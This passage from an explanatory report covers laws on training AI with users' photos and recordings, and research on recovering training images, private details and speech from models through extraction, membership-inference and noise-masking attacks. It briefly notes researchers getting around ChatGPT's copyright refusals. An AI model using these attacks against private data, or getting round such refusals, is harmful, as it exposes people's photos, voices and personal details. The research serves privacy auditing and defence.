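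Many AI companies now use terms with wording similar to Ring's. In its advice to businesses after the case, the FTC said that Ring had obtained only "check-the-box" consent and that this did not give people real control. This suggests that disclosing the training only in terms that every customer has to accept may be unfair, even if the terms are accurate.

In the Alexa case, also from 2023, the government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes failed to delete them when parents asked, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The FTC said Amazon had kept using such data for its algorithms. Amazon paid $25 million and had to delete children's profiles that had been inactive for 18 months, unless a parent wanted to keep them.

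The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reported that the order barred Amazon from using recordings "for the creation or improvement of any data product" if people had asked the company to delete them. The order did not require Amazon to delete Alexa's speech models, and this restriction did not help parents who had never asked for deletion.

All three companies settled, so no judge ruled after a trial that the FTC can require a company to destroy a model. The agency has obtained similar orders against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children.

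### The 2024 warning and enforcement since

In February 2024 the FTC warned companies against quietly changing their terms to train AI on data they already held. It wrote that this may be unfair or deceptive if people learn of the change only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). The agency cited its case two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course and had rewritten its privacy policy to share customers' data. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024) interpreted the warning more strictly, saying that companies need active consent to apply a material change to data already collected.

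The recent default changes described earlier mostly avoid this problem, because Google, Meta and Anthropic all told users about them. A company would be at greater legal risk if it trained on pictures collected under its old terms, because people could not have considered the new use when they uploaded them.

In March 2026, the FTC brought its first section 5 privacy case under its current chair, Andrew Ferguson, against the dating site OkCupid, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026). OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data, without contractual limits on their use. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. The FTC alleged that the company had no business relationship with OkCupid, but that OkCupid's founders had invested in it.

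The recipient was Clarifai, a face recognition company. It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and it confirmed that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything, and the remedies it announced against OkCupid did not include deleting models. OkCupid paid nothing, and the trade site Global Dating Insights explains that the FTC cannot fine companies for this type of violation, whereas the children's privacy law used against Amazon allows penalties.

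Venable notes that the OkCupid order also lacks the compliance programme that many earlier privacy orders imposed. The order does bar the company from misrepresenting what its privacy controls do. Similar terms in an order against an AI company would make it unlawful for the company to overstate what its training switch does.

In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders in another deception case, against Cox Media Group and two other firms. The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Neither this case nor OkCupid's tested whether a company may train by default if it discloses this.

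### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects the personal information of a child under 13, including photos and voice recordings. The law covers services aimed at children under 13 and services that know they are dealing with such a child.

The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A parent must now consent separately before a service discloses a child's information to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC said that disclosing data to train or develop AI is not integral. A parent can therefore let a child use a talking toy but refuse to allow its maker to pass the recordings to an AI developer.

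A company does not need the separate consent to train its own models, because that consent covers disclosure to others. It still needs the parent's original consent, and the amended rule bars it from keeping children's data indefinitely. Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau during the Alexa case, said the law does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

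COPPA protects information that a service collects from a child. It would not help Mara's son, because Mara, an adult, uploaded the kitchen photo to a general assistant. If her son had asked a children's smart speaker about the tablets, the law would have applied to the recording of his voice.

### Illinois and the written release

Illinois comes closest to requiring opt-in consent. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing why it wants the data and for how long, and get a written release. The person can sign the release electronically, but a training setting that the company turned on by default would not count as one.

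The law excludes ordinary photographs, so storing Mara's picture of her son would not violate it. Measuring the boy's face to produce a faceprint without a release could violate it, even though his mother uploaded the picture and he has no account, because the law gives bystanders the same protection as customers in this respect.

People can sue for themselves and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed in May, argues that a person can claim once for each duty the company broke. It relies on an amendment to the law and on a federal appeals court's ruling that April in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad*. It alleges breaches of five duties, which could mean up to $25,000 per person, or $2.5 billion for 100,000 people.

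Those sums have made companies take the law seriously. Meta paid $650 million to settle claims over a Facebook feature that recognised faces in photos, and $68.5 million over Instagram. Texas enforces its biometric law itself and obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024. According to the Loevy & Loevy complaint, Meta has withheld AI voice translation for Reels, its short videos, only in Illinois and Texas. If so, a strict consent rule can lead a company to withhold a feature instead of asking users for permission.

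The plaintiffs in that case, seven broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators, say Meta trained speech models on their published recordings. They want the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without their voices. Their difficulty is showing that the models involve "voiceprints". They argue that the models' weights encode each speaker's distinctive features, but a speech model can learn general patterns of pronunciation without anyone computing a profile that identifies a speaker. The court may need technical evidence about what these models retain.

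### Proving that a company trained on a face

A second group of Illinois cases concerns social media photos. A suit filed on 4 September 2026 and announced by the law firm Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026) accuses Meta of using Facebook and Instagram images to develop NameTag, the face recognition feature for its glasses, and to train image generators. The suit also covers pictures people gave to Meta's AI models in prompts.

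Meta has asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss a proposed class action over training AI on users' faces, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their particular photos, which is probably true because only Meta has the records. If judges demand such proof at the outset, people will rarely be able to enforce the consent rule against AI training. Meta may have to hand over documents showing whether it used the plaintiffs' photos if a case is allowed to proceed.

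Meta also argues that BIPA exempts it because it owns a financial services subsidiary. If a court accepted this, the exemption could defeat other claims against the company under the Illinois law, whatever it had done with users' faces.

Two further rulings in 2026 favoured plaintiffs. In February a judge held that the California-law clause in Facebook's terms could not deprive Illinois residents of their state's protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026). In June the same judge let iPhone users sue Apple as a group over face recognition in its Photos app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). Neither ruling decided whether the company had broken the law.

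Terms of use can matter more outside the European Union than within it. A federal judge in California said that Meta's privacy and use terms would be "controlling" in a suit claiming that the company secretly captured Facebook users' voiceprints, according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*.

### The suits over Meta's glasses

Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued Meta and Luxottica of America on 4 March 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Their case, in federal court in northern California, relies heavily on advertising for the glasses. According to *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026), Meta had sold them as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could view and label them for AI development. Another complaint from that month, *Stearns v Meta Samasource and Luxottica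 complaint* (2026), published by the consumer watchdog Truth in Advertising, also names the Kenyan contractor's company, Samasource, as a defendant.

On 31 August the plaintiffs in the first case added people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let the footage be stored, used for training or inspected by workers overseas. The distinction is sensible because someone who poses for a friend's photo has no reason to expect an annotator in another country to see it.

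Bystanders need a different legal theory from buyers, because they bought nothing and can't say that the slogan influenced a purchase. Wiretap law may help some of them, since California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording. Mara's husband, whose phone call her device picked up, might have such a claim in California. Jonas, who said nothing, would have to rely on broader privacy rights, which are weaker in a public place.

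By September, over 70 people who had used the glasses were suing, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026). Sellers (2026) reports in *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* that one 230-page complaint combines wiretap claims with the theory that the glasses are a defective product. Sellers adds that insurers are narrowing their cover for claims over data gathering and generative AI, so companies may have to pay more of the cost of such cases themselves.

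In a separate proposed class action, a user says his glasses recorded several conversations although he had not said the wake phrase, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. His account is compatible with the Hamburg authority's finding that false activations are rare.

Meta told Fortune that it disagrees with the allegations in the first case and will fight them. Meta can point to its terms, which mention human review, but the plaintiffs can answer that few buyers would read them after seeing the slogan. The case was still at an early stage in October, when the court had combined related suits and the bystander class was only a proposal, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*.

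Even if the plaintiffs won on the advertising claims, the default might not change. Meta could drop the slogan, describe the contractors prominently and keep picture storage switched on. The privacy and wiretap claims threaten the practice more directly, because Meta would still lack the consent of people nearby even with better advertising.

### State laws on disclosure

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025 to require covered companies, from July 2026, to say in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models.

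These laws make it harder for a company to say nothing about training, as Amazon did in the privacy policy that King and colleagues studied. They also give the FTC and state authorities a clear statement to check against the company's conduct. But neither law requires a company to ask Mara before it trains on her photo.

### Brazil's order against Meta

On 2 July 2024, before completing an investigation, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Meta had changed its privacy policy on 26 June to allow such training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos.

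The Brazilian authority doubted that legitimate interests could justify the training, since posts may contain sensitive data. It also found that Meta had not explained the change clearly, had made it too hard to object, and would use children's pictures without adequate protection. Brazil's law, like the EU's GDPR, recognises legitimate interests as a legal basis, so the dispute resembled the one in Cologne a year later.

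On 30 August the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta accepted a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify people by email and in its apps, and to provide a simpler objection form that people without accounts could also use. It also agreed not to train on the data of users under 18 while the authority continued its examination. Meta could train on adults' posts unless they objected, and the ANPD did not order it to delete any model.

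### The United Kingdom and China

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU. Meta paused its plan to train on British users' public posts in June 2024 after the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised concerns, and went ahead that September with a simpler objection form. The ICO said that it had not approved the training and that Meta was responsible for showing it complied with the law, which left the ICO free to act later.

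China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, in February 2024. It requires providers that train on users' input to offer a convenient way to opt out, such as a voice command or an option no more than four clicks from the main screen. Training on sensitive personal information, which in Chinese law includes biometric data, generally requires separate consent. The document allows providers to collect most other input for training unless the user opts out.

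### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Default the rules permit | Who has to act | Deletion of a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law, adults | On, if the company does not mislead people or treat them unfairly | The user; the FTC after a violation | The FTC has obtained it in settlements |
| US federal law, children under 13 | Off until a parent consents, with separate consent for passing data to outside AI developers | The company | The FTC obtained it from Kurbo |
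| Illinois, faceprints and voiceprints | Off until the person signs a release | The company; the person can sue | Plaintiffs have requested it |
| Brazil, Meta's 2024 plan | On for adults' public posts, after clear notice | The user or non-user, by objecting | Not part of the order |
| United Kingdom | On, if legitimate interests apply | The company must justify it; the user can object | Not part of the ICO's 2024 response to Meta |
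| European Union | On, if legitimate interests apply and no stricter rule covers the data | The company must justify it; the person can object | Regulators can order it if proportionate |
| China, 2024 technical document | On for most input, with an accessible off switch | The user | Not addressed |

In most of these places, companies can therefore train on an adult's ordinary photos unless that person opts out. The places differ in how much a company must justify beforehand. In the EU, it must be able to defend its necessity and balancing assessments even if nobody was deceived, while in most of the United States an honest notice meets much of what the law requires.

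The United States nevertheless has the longest record of making companies delete models. Everalbum had to delete specialised face recognition models, and the order against Ring covered models and algorithms derived from one company's videos. Deletion would be harder to justify for a general assistant that has learned from millions of people's uploads and a vast amount of other material. It would punish the developer far beyond the value of any one person's picture and take the product away from everyone who uses it. A court might prefer to award damages or to order the developer to leave the unlawful data out of the next version. Under such an order, the developer could keep using the existing model until it was ready to replace it.

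## Experiments that recover images and visual details from models

In the Illinois cases, Meta argues that people cannot show it trained on their particular photos. The model itself may contain some evidence of which photos were used, and researchers have developed several ways to look for it. Their experiments also address the more practical worry that a stranger could extract a private picture, or something shown in it, from a model.

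### What researchers measure

An extraction attack succeeds when it makes a model output a near-copy of a training image. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between two images by squaring the differences between their pixels, averaging them and taking the square root. The result is 0 for identical images and at most 1. They counted a distance of 0.15 or less as extraction. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The attacker's procedure may not start from the target image, because returning an image it was given would not show that the image came from the model.

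Under this strict definition, a portrait drawn by a model counts as extraction only if it nearly matches a particular training photo, however recognisable the person is.

In membership inference, the attacker already has the image and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. The attack gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of training images it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of other images it flags by mistake. Many papers also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training image scores higher than a randomly chosen other image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that average measures such as the AUC do not show whether an attack can identify even a few training images with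 confidence. They recommended reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

Researchers can also test whether a model supplies a detail it could have learned only by training on the image. Suppose someone crops the bank letter out of Mara's photo and asks a model what was under the medicine bottle. A correct answer might be a lucky guess, because many kitchen tables have letters on them. It is evidence of memorization if a similar model that never trained on the photo does clearly worse. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) likewise argues that reproducing a training passage proves little unless researchers run the same procedure on comparable passages the model has never seen.

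### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an investigator has 1,000,000 photos, of which a company trained on 10,000. The investigator's attack correctly flags 100 of the training photos (a true positive rate of 1%) and wrongly flags 990 of the other 990,000 (a false positive rate of 0.1%). About 91% of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the attack is ten times as likely to flag a training photo as any other photo.

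Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out that existing attacks offer few guarantees about this rate, and they propose a method that can be added to other attacks to limit it.

Laboratory tests usually hide the problem because they contain equal numbers of training images and other images. With 500,000 of each, the same attack would produce 5,000 correct flags and 500 false ones, so about 91% of the flags would be right. Rezaei and Liu (2020) argue in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* that, in practice, most items someone might want to check were never in the training set. An attack that scores well in the laboratory can therefore still be too unreliable to tell one person that a company used their photo.

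### Near-copies from image generators

The best-known extraction results concern diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Nasr and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on 160 million captioned images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in total.

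The researchers looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 generated pictures were nearly identical. A diffusion model normally draws something different each time, so these pictures were probably reproductions of a training image. The researchers then compared them with the originals. They found 94 near-copies using the distance measure, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. In 58% of the extracted images, the main subject was a recognisable person.

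Most of these images had appeared at least 100 times in the training set. The researchers had deliberately searched among duplicates, so this result does not measure how often the model memorizes a picture that appears once. To test that separately, they tried to extract the images least like anything else in the training data. They recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set. They recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen, a larger Google model that went through more training on a smaller dataset, and each of those 3 had appeared only once.

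The Imagen result is more relevant to private photos, since a picture of someone's kitchen table normally has no copies on the web. Three in 500 is a low rate, and the researchers had picked the images most likely to be vulnerable. But the result shows that a model can memorize an image it has not seen many times.

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) recovered training images from newer systems, including the commercial product Midjourney v4, using far less computation than earlier work. Some were what Webster calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training image but vary part of it. These appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicate training images.

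Most attacks of this kind require extra information or resources. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists what the attackers relied on, such as known captions, access to the training set or several models trained for comparison. A stranger who wanted Mara's photo would not know what caption, if any, the company had given it. People who fine-tune an image generator on a few photos of themselves and post the model online face a different risk. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack that uses the published weights of such models.

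### The "déjà vu" test

Many models that interpret images cannot generate them, so an attacker has no output to compare with a training image. *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) introduces a test for one such model, CLIP, which converts images and captions into lists of numbers and places matching pairs close together.

It is difficult to distinguish a model's memory of a particular photo from its general knowledge. If a model associates a stretch of water with a black swan, it may have memorized one photo, or most of the water in its training data may have had black swans on it. The researchers therefore trained two models on separate random samples of the same collection. Both models learned the same general associations, but each photo was used to train only one of them.

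They then used each model to search a separate public set of images for the closest matches to a photo's caption, which seldom mentions everything in the picture. An object detector listed the objects in those matches. If the matches from the model trained on the photo shared more objects with the photo than the other model's matches did, the researchers attributed the difference to memorization.

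With 10 million training pairs and 200 passes through the data, the model that had trained on a photo beat the other model on more photos than it lost on, a difference equal to 9.1% of all photos. The gap narrowed as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs and widened with more passes. Memorization was also very uneven, so a harmless-looking average can hide serious exposure of a few people's pictures. For the few most affected photos, the two models' scores for recovering objects differed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

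The test detects only objects, so it might show that a model connects Mara's caption with an envelope, but not that the model retained her address. *Captured by Captions* (2025) criticizes the test for ignoring spatial relationships and visual patterns, and proposes a measure based on the model's internal representations instead. The original test also requires two specially trained models, so outsiders cannot run it on a finished product. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues later found a way to estimate general associations without training a second model. By that measure, open-source models typically memorized less overall than similar models trained on only part of the data.

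Research on video is at an earlier stage. *MultiMem* (2026) measured memorization in models that learn from video, sound and text together, and found that testing the data types two at a time was not enough. A privacy check limited to pictures and captions could miss something the model memorized from a smart glasses recording.

### Private details that have nothing to do with the task

An assistant does not need Mara's bank letter to read the label on her medicine bottle. *Watch Out Your Album!* (Ju, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training ignores such irrelevant details, using two open models that take images and answer in text, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL.

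Their reasoning starts from the fact that a developer adjusts the model's weights after each small batch of examples, here 32 at a time. Across the whole dataset, a name in the corner of a picture is unrelated to the right answer. But within one batch, the name may happen to appear beside several answers of the same kind, and the adjustment can reinforce that coincidence as if it were useful.

The researchers invented usernames and matching ID numbers and stamped them onto half of the images in standard question-answering datasets. The questions and answers never referred to the stamps. After fine-tuning each model for one pass over the data, they showed it new images stamped with either a username from training or an unfamiliar one, without the ID number. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether the username was from training.

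For Qwen-VL on one dataset, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. The baseline was already 85.5%, because the usernames were visible in the test images and a probe can learn to sort a handful of names even if the model hasn't memorized them. Only the increase over the baseline, which was more than 4.5 points, is evidence of memorization.

The probe also exceeded 90% when the researchers asked the model for the missing ID number. They interpret this as a sign that the model had linked each name to its number. A simpler explanation is that the probe was detecting the familiar username still in the picture. When they asked the model directly for the number, it was right 0% of the time. They acknowledge that existing attacks cannot extract information from such faint traces.

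The set-up also exaggerates what would happen to one person's photo. Each of the five usernames appeared in roughly a tenth of the training images, while Mara's letter would appear once. But the experiment does show that training can leave a trace of a detail even when it is irrelevant to the task, so a company cannot assume that a bank letter is harmless because nobody asked about it.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies the same problem in text, including in health records whose personal details appear in the input but not in the answers the model is trained to give. Its main attack gives the model the exact words just before a personal detail in the training text and checks whether the model produces the detail next. This works as a worst-case test, but few real attackers would have those words.

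### What questions in text can miss

*Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking a model is not a reliable way to find out what it has retained, at least for models that can generate both images and text. This makes the 0% result less reassuring.

Researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in writing. They gave it only the film titles and turned web search off. They checked the drawings and descriptions against a list of details. The drawings failed about 6% of the checks, and the descriptions failed 45%. The model invented characters in its descriptions but never in its drawings.

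The researchers repeated the experiment with two open models and 600 synthetic portraits, each with an invented name. After fine-tuning, the models could draw the right face for a name, with the correct hair, eyes and accessories. But they did barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about those features.

This does not overturn Ju and colleagues' result, because their models produce only text. But many current assistants also generate images, and a company that checks for private data only by asking written questions could miss what the model can draw. The posters are weak evidence about personal photos, since copies of the posters are all over the internet. The researchers also had to get around ChatGPT's copyright refusals before it would draw them, so a refusal does not mean that the model lacks the image.

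### How a membership test measured the age of photos

By 2024, membership attacks on models that answer questions about images seemed to work well, with AUC scores above 0.8. Most of the evidence came from the test set VL-MIA. In its main part, the training images came from a collection of photos gathered from the photo site Flickr before 2014. The other images were Flickr photos from after January 2024, which could not have been in the models' training data.

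Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, noticed that an attack could succeed on this test by telling old photos from new ones. They trained a small image classifier on 300 of the pictures without using the model under attack. The classifier scored an AUC of 0.991 on the rest, higher than any of the real attacks.

They also built a test in which every picture came from the training data, but half came from a different source. The attacks should have scored about 0.5, the level of chance. One reached 0.848 on LLaVA-1.5, so it was detecting the source of the pictures, not whether the model had trained on them. When Zhu and colleagues drew both groups at random from the same collections, the attacks did only slightly better than chance.

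Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, using a model they had trained on public data so that they knew exactly which images were in its training data. They assembled 6,000 images, half of them from the training data, and matched the two halves for period and type. Ten attacks scored between 0.407 and 0.527. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best attack identified 7.8% of the training images, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have identified.

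The two studies are convincing because they independently found the same flaw and used different models to correct it. Their negative result is limited in scope because Miyamoto and colleagues tested one fairly small model with pictures from the web, and did not study models that a developer later fine-tunes on a smaller private collection.

Newer attacks have not settled the question. *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's responses to an image and to a damaged copy of it, on the theory that damage affects the responses differently when the image is from the model's training data. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one written answer, which makes it the most realistic attack on a commercial assistant. It has the model describe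 an image and uses CLIP to measure how well the description fits, since a model should describe images from its training data more accurately.

The attack scored 0.821 on LLaVA-1.5, where it identified 9% of training images at a false positive rate of 1%. On GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, it identified 27% at a false positive rate of 5%. Li and colleagues used VL-MIA, which is not a fair test, so these results are less worrying than they would otherwise be. A model might describe the older photos better because they show the kinds of scene it learned from, whether or not it trained on those exact files. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not publish lists of their training images, so nobody outside the companies can confirm which of the 200 test images their models were trained on.

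Li and colleagues propose flagging any picture that scores above the average for unseen pictures. If scores spread evenly around that average, this would wrongly flag about half of all unseen pictures. In the earlier example of a million photos, that would mean nearly 500,000 false positives.

The table compares the recent experiments on models that take images and answer in text, along with the ChatGPT-5 test.

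| Study | Model | Data | Access needed | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues | Qwen-VL, fine-tuned | Images stamped with invented usernames and IDs | Internal activity for the probe; chat for direct questions | Probe over 90% accurate; no IDs recovered by asking | Probe 85.5% accurate before fine-tuning on the stamps |
| Aerni and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Nine film posters | Public website | Drawings failed about 6% of checks | Written descriptions failed 45% |
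| Zhu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 and three other open model families | Random splits of real training collections | Answers and word probabilities | Slightly better than chance | AUC 0.5 |
| Miyamoto and colleagues | OpenCLIP-LLaVA | 6,000 matched images | Answers and word probabilities | AUC 0.407 to 0.527 | AUC 0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | VL-MIA, 600 images | One written answer | AUC 0.821 | AUC 0.991 for a classifier that ignores the model |
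| Li and colleagues | GPT-4; Claude 3 Haiku | VL-MIA, 200 images | One written answer | AUC 0.736; 0.738 | No fair comparison, for the same reason |

### When a membership test could work

Zhu and colleagues explain why the attacks perform poorly. Developers train large models on huge collections, often in a single pass, so one picture has little effect. Developers also replace the original captions with better ones that outsiders never see. And pictures vary so much in how easy they are to describe that the variation hides any sign that a particular picture was used in training.

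The attacks become feasible when one of these conditions changes, such as when a developer fine-tunes a model with many passes over a small dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that control robots, which developers often train this way. A company that makes many passes over a few thousand labelled pictures from smart glasses would expose them more than one that makes a single pass over billions of images. Users cannot tell from a notice like Google's which kind of training applies to them.

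An attacker also does better if they have the exact text that accompanied the picture in training. Mara knows what she asked about her medicine, but if a reviewer rewrote the assistant's answer, she doesn't know the new wording.

Finally, an attacker can test many pictures together. Signals too weak to be useful for one photo can add up over a hundred, so someone who has used smart glasses for two years might learn whether a company trained on their pictures as a group. To avoid repeating the mistake in VL-MIA, they would need a comparable set of pictures that the company had never received, ideally from the same camera and period.

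Even then, a court might want more evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that such evidence requires a known false positive rate, which an outsider usually cannot calculate without an otherwise identical model trained without the disputed data. Attacks also often flag items that merely resemble a training example, as Rezaei and Liu found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). If Mara took three photos of the bottle and uploaded one, an attack might flag all three.

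The 2024 paper accepts extraction as sounder proof and also recommends planting a random marker, known as a canary. Mara could put a slip of paper with a random six-digit number beside the bottle before taking the photo. Suppose the model, later shown the photo with the number covered, rated her number as more likely than any of the other 999,999. The odds of that happening by chance would be one in a million. But she would need access to the model's probabilities, which consumer apps seldom show, and the test would work only if the model had memorized the number from a single photo. A negative result would not prove that the company had left her photo out of the training data.

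### Memorization and inference

A model can reveal something private about a picture it wasn't trained on. If Mara uploads a new photo of her street and an assistant works out which town she lives in, it may have inferred the town from the shop signs, the road markings and the style of the houses. This kind of inference works just as well on a new photo from someone who has never used the product before. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that models can sometimes infer personal attributes from context even when a text contains no direct identifiers.

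Suppose the model trained on an earlier upload that showed the bank letter. If it then gave Mara's address in response to a photo that contained no clue to it, that would be memorization. To distinguish memorization from inference, researchers can put the same question to a comparable model that never trained on the earlier upload. If both models name the town, they inferred it from the new photo.

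Opting out of training prevents a company's future models from memorizing a person's pictures, but it doesn't prevent inference, which needs only a capable model and a photo. A stranger could still use a model to work out someone's location from a holiday photo. For the same reason, an assistant's ability to guess where a picture was taken is not evidence that the company trained on the user's photos.

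*DP^2-VL* (2026) describes an attacker who obtains someone's private photos and fine-tunes a model on them, together with descriptions that name the person. Anyone who later shows the model a different picture of that person can get their name and details of their property and relationships, because the model recognises them from the photos it was trained on. The attacker wrote these private facts into the training answers, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. Still, the attack shows that these models can link a person's face to private facts about them if the training data contain both.

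### Users' uploads and commercial products

None of these experiments extracted a picture that a consumer had uploaded to a commercial assistant. Webster obtained training images from Midjourney, and Aerni and colleagues got near-perfect copies of film posters from ChatGPT-5, so released products do sometimes reproduce their training images. But the posters were famous public images, and Webster did not trace any image to a customer's upload.

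A stranger who types questions into an assistant is unlikely to obtain a particular person's kitchen photo. Attacks on image generators worked mainly on heavily duplicated pictures. For models trained in the ordinary way, fair tests of whether an item was in the training data performed close to chance. Direct questions failed to recover even ID numbers that had appeared in images across thousands of training steps.

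Published extraction experiments are weak evidence that models contain no private photos uploaded by users. Researchers can recognise a copy only if they have the original, and they don't have access to private uploads. Many also avoid private material on purpose. Nasr and colleagues attacked models trained on public images and printed only pictures of public figures. The companies are best placed to run the test because they hold both the uploads and the model weights.

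An attack that fails on a model may also succeed after the model is trained further. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) studied three text models that had memorized email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of messages from the collapsed energy company. Further training on factual questions that contained no personal information made the addresses easier to extract. The models did not produce decoy addresses they had never seen, so they were not simply guessing more often. The usual checks before release would not have revealed the change. The study covers only email addresses from one collection, and nobody has shown the same effect for pictures. But a developer that tests a model for leaks and then continues to train it would be wise to test it again.

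## Experiments that recover speech and speaker identity from models

When Mara asked aloud about her tablets, the recording captured her words, the sound of her voice and her husband's phone call in the background. A model trained on the recording could retain any of these. Which of them an outsider can recover depends partly on what the model produces.

A speech recogniser turns speech into text, so its output can reveal words but not a voice. A speech generator reads text aloud, and its output can reveal how someone sounds. Most current generators imitate the voice in a short sample that the user supplies. Audio language models answer questions about a recording, often in text. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) explains that some, such as Moshi, learn from text and speech together and can produce both. These models could in principle reveal words, voices and background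 sounds.

### Replacing a name with noise

*Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) introduced noise masking, the best-known attack on speech recognisers. The researchers trained a recogniser on about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings. They then took about 9,600 training sentences in which a name follows "mister" and replaced the name, plus a tenth of a second on either side, with silence or with noise such as music or café chatter.

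When the researchers masked a name in the audio, the recogniser often wrote a name in the gap, which a system transcribing only the audio would have skipped. In one sentence, they masked "soames" and it wrote "havisham", a name from elsewhere in the training data. They repeated the test with new recordings and with synthetic voices. The table gives the results for names masked with silence.

| Recording with the name silenced | Correct name | Any name from the training data |
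|---|---|---|
| Training recording | 11.8% | 55.2% |
| Training sentence, synthetic voice | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| New recording | 0.9% | 49.1% |
| New sentence, synthetic voice | 1.9% | 35.8% |

The 55.2% mostly reflects a general tendency to supply names, since the recogniser did so almost as often for recordings it had never trained on. The correct names are better evidence of memorization. The recogniser produced far more of them for its own training recordings, but most of that advantage disappeared when a synthetic voice read the same sentence. It had apparently linked the name to one reader's delivery as well as to the surrounding words. The length of the gap also helped it produce the right name, since the rate of correct names fell to about 6% when the silences had a fixed length.

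A stranger trying to learn which drug Mara takes would not have her recording. The stranger could play the recogniser a synthetic voice saying "how often can I take" followed by a burst of noise, and the recogniser might well transcribe the noise as the name of a drug. But the stranger could not tell whether that name came from Mara, another customer or ordinary usage.

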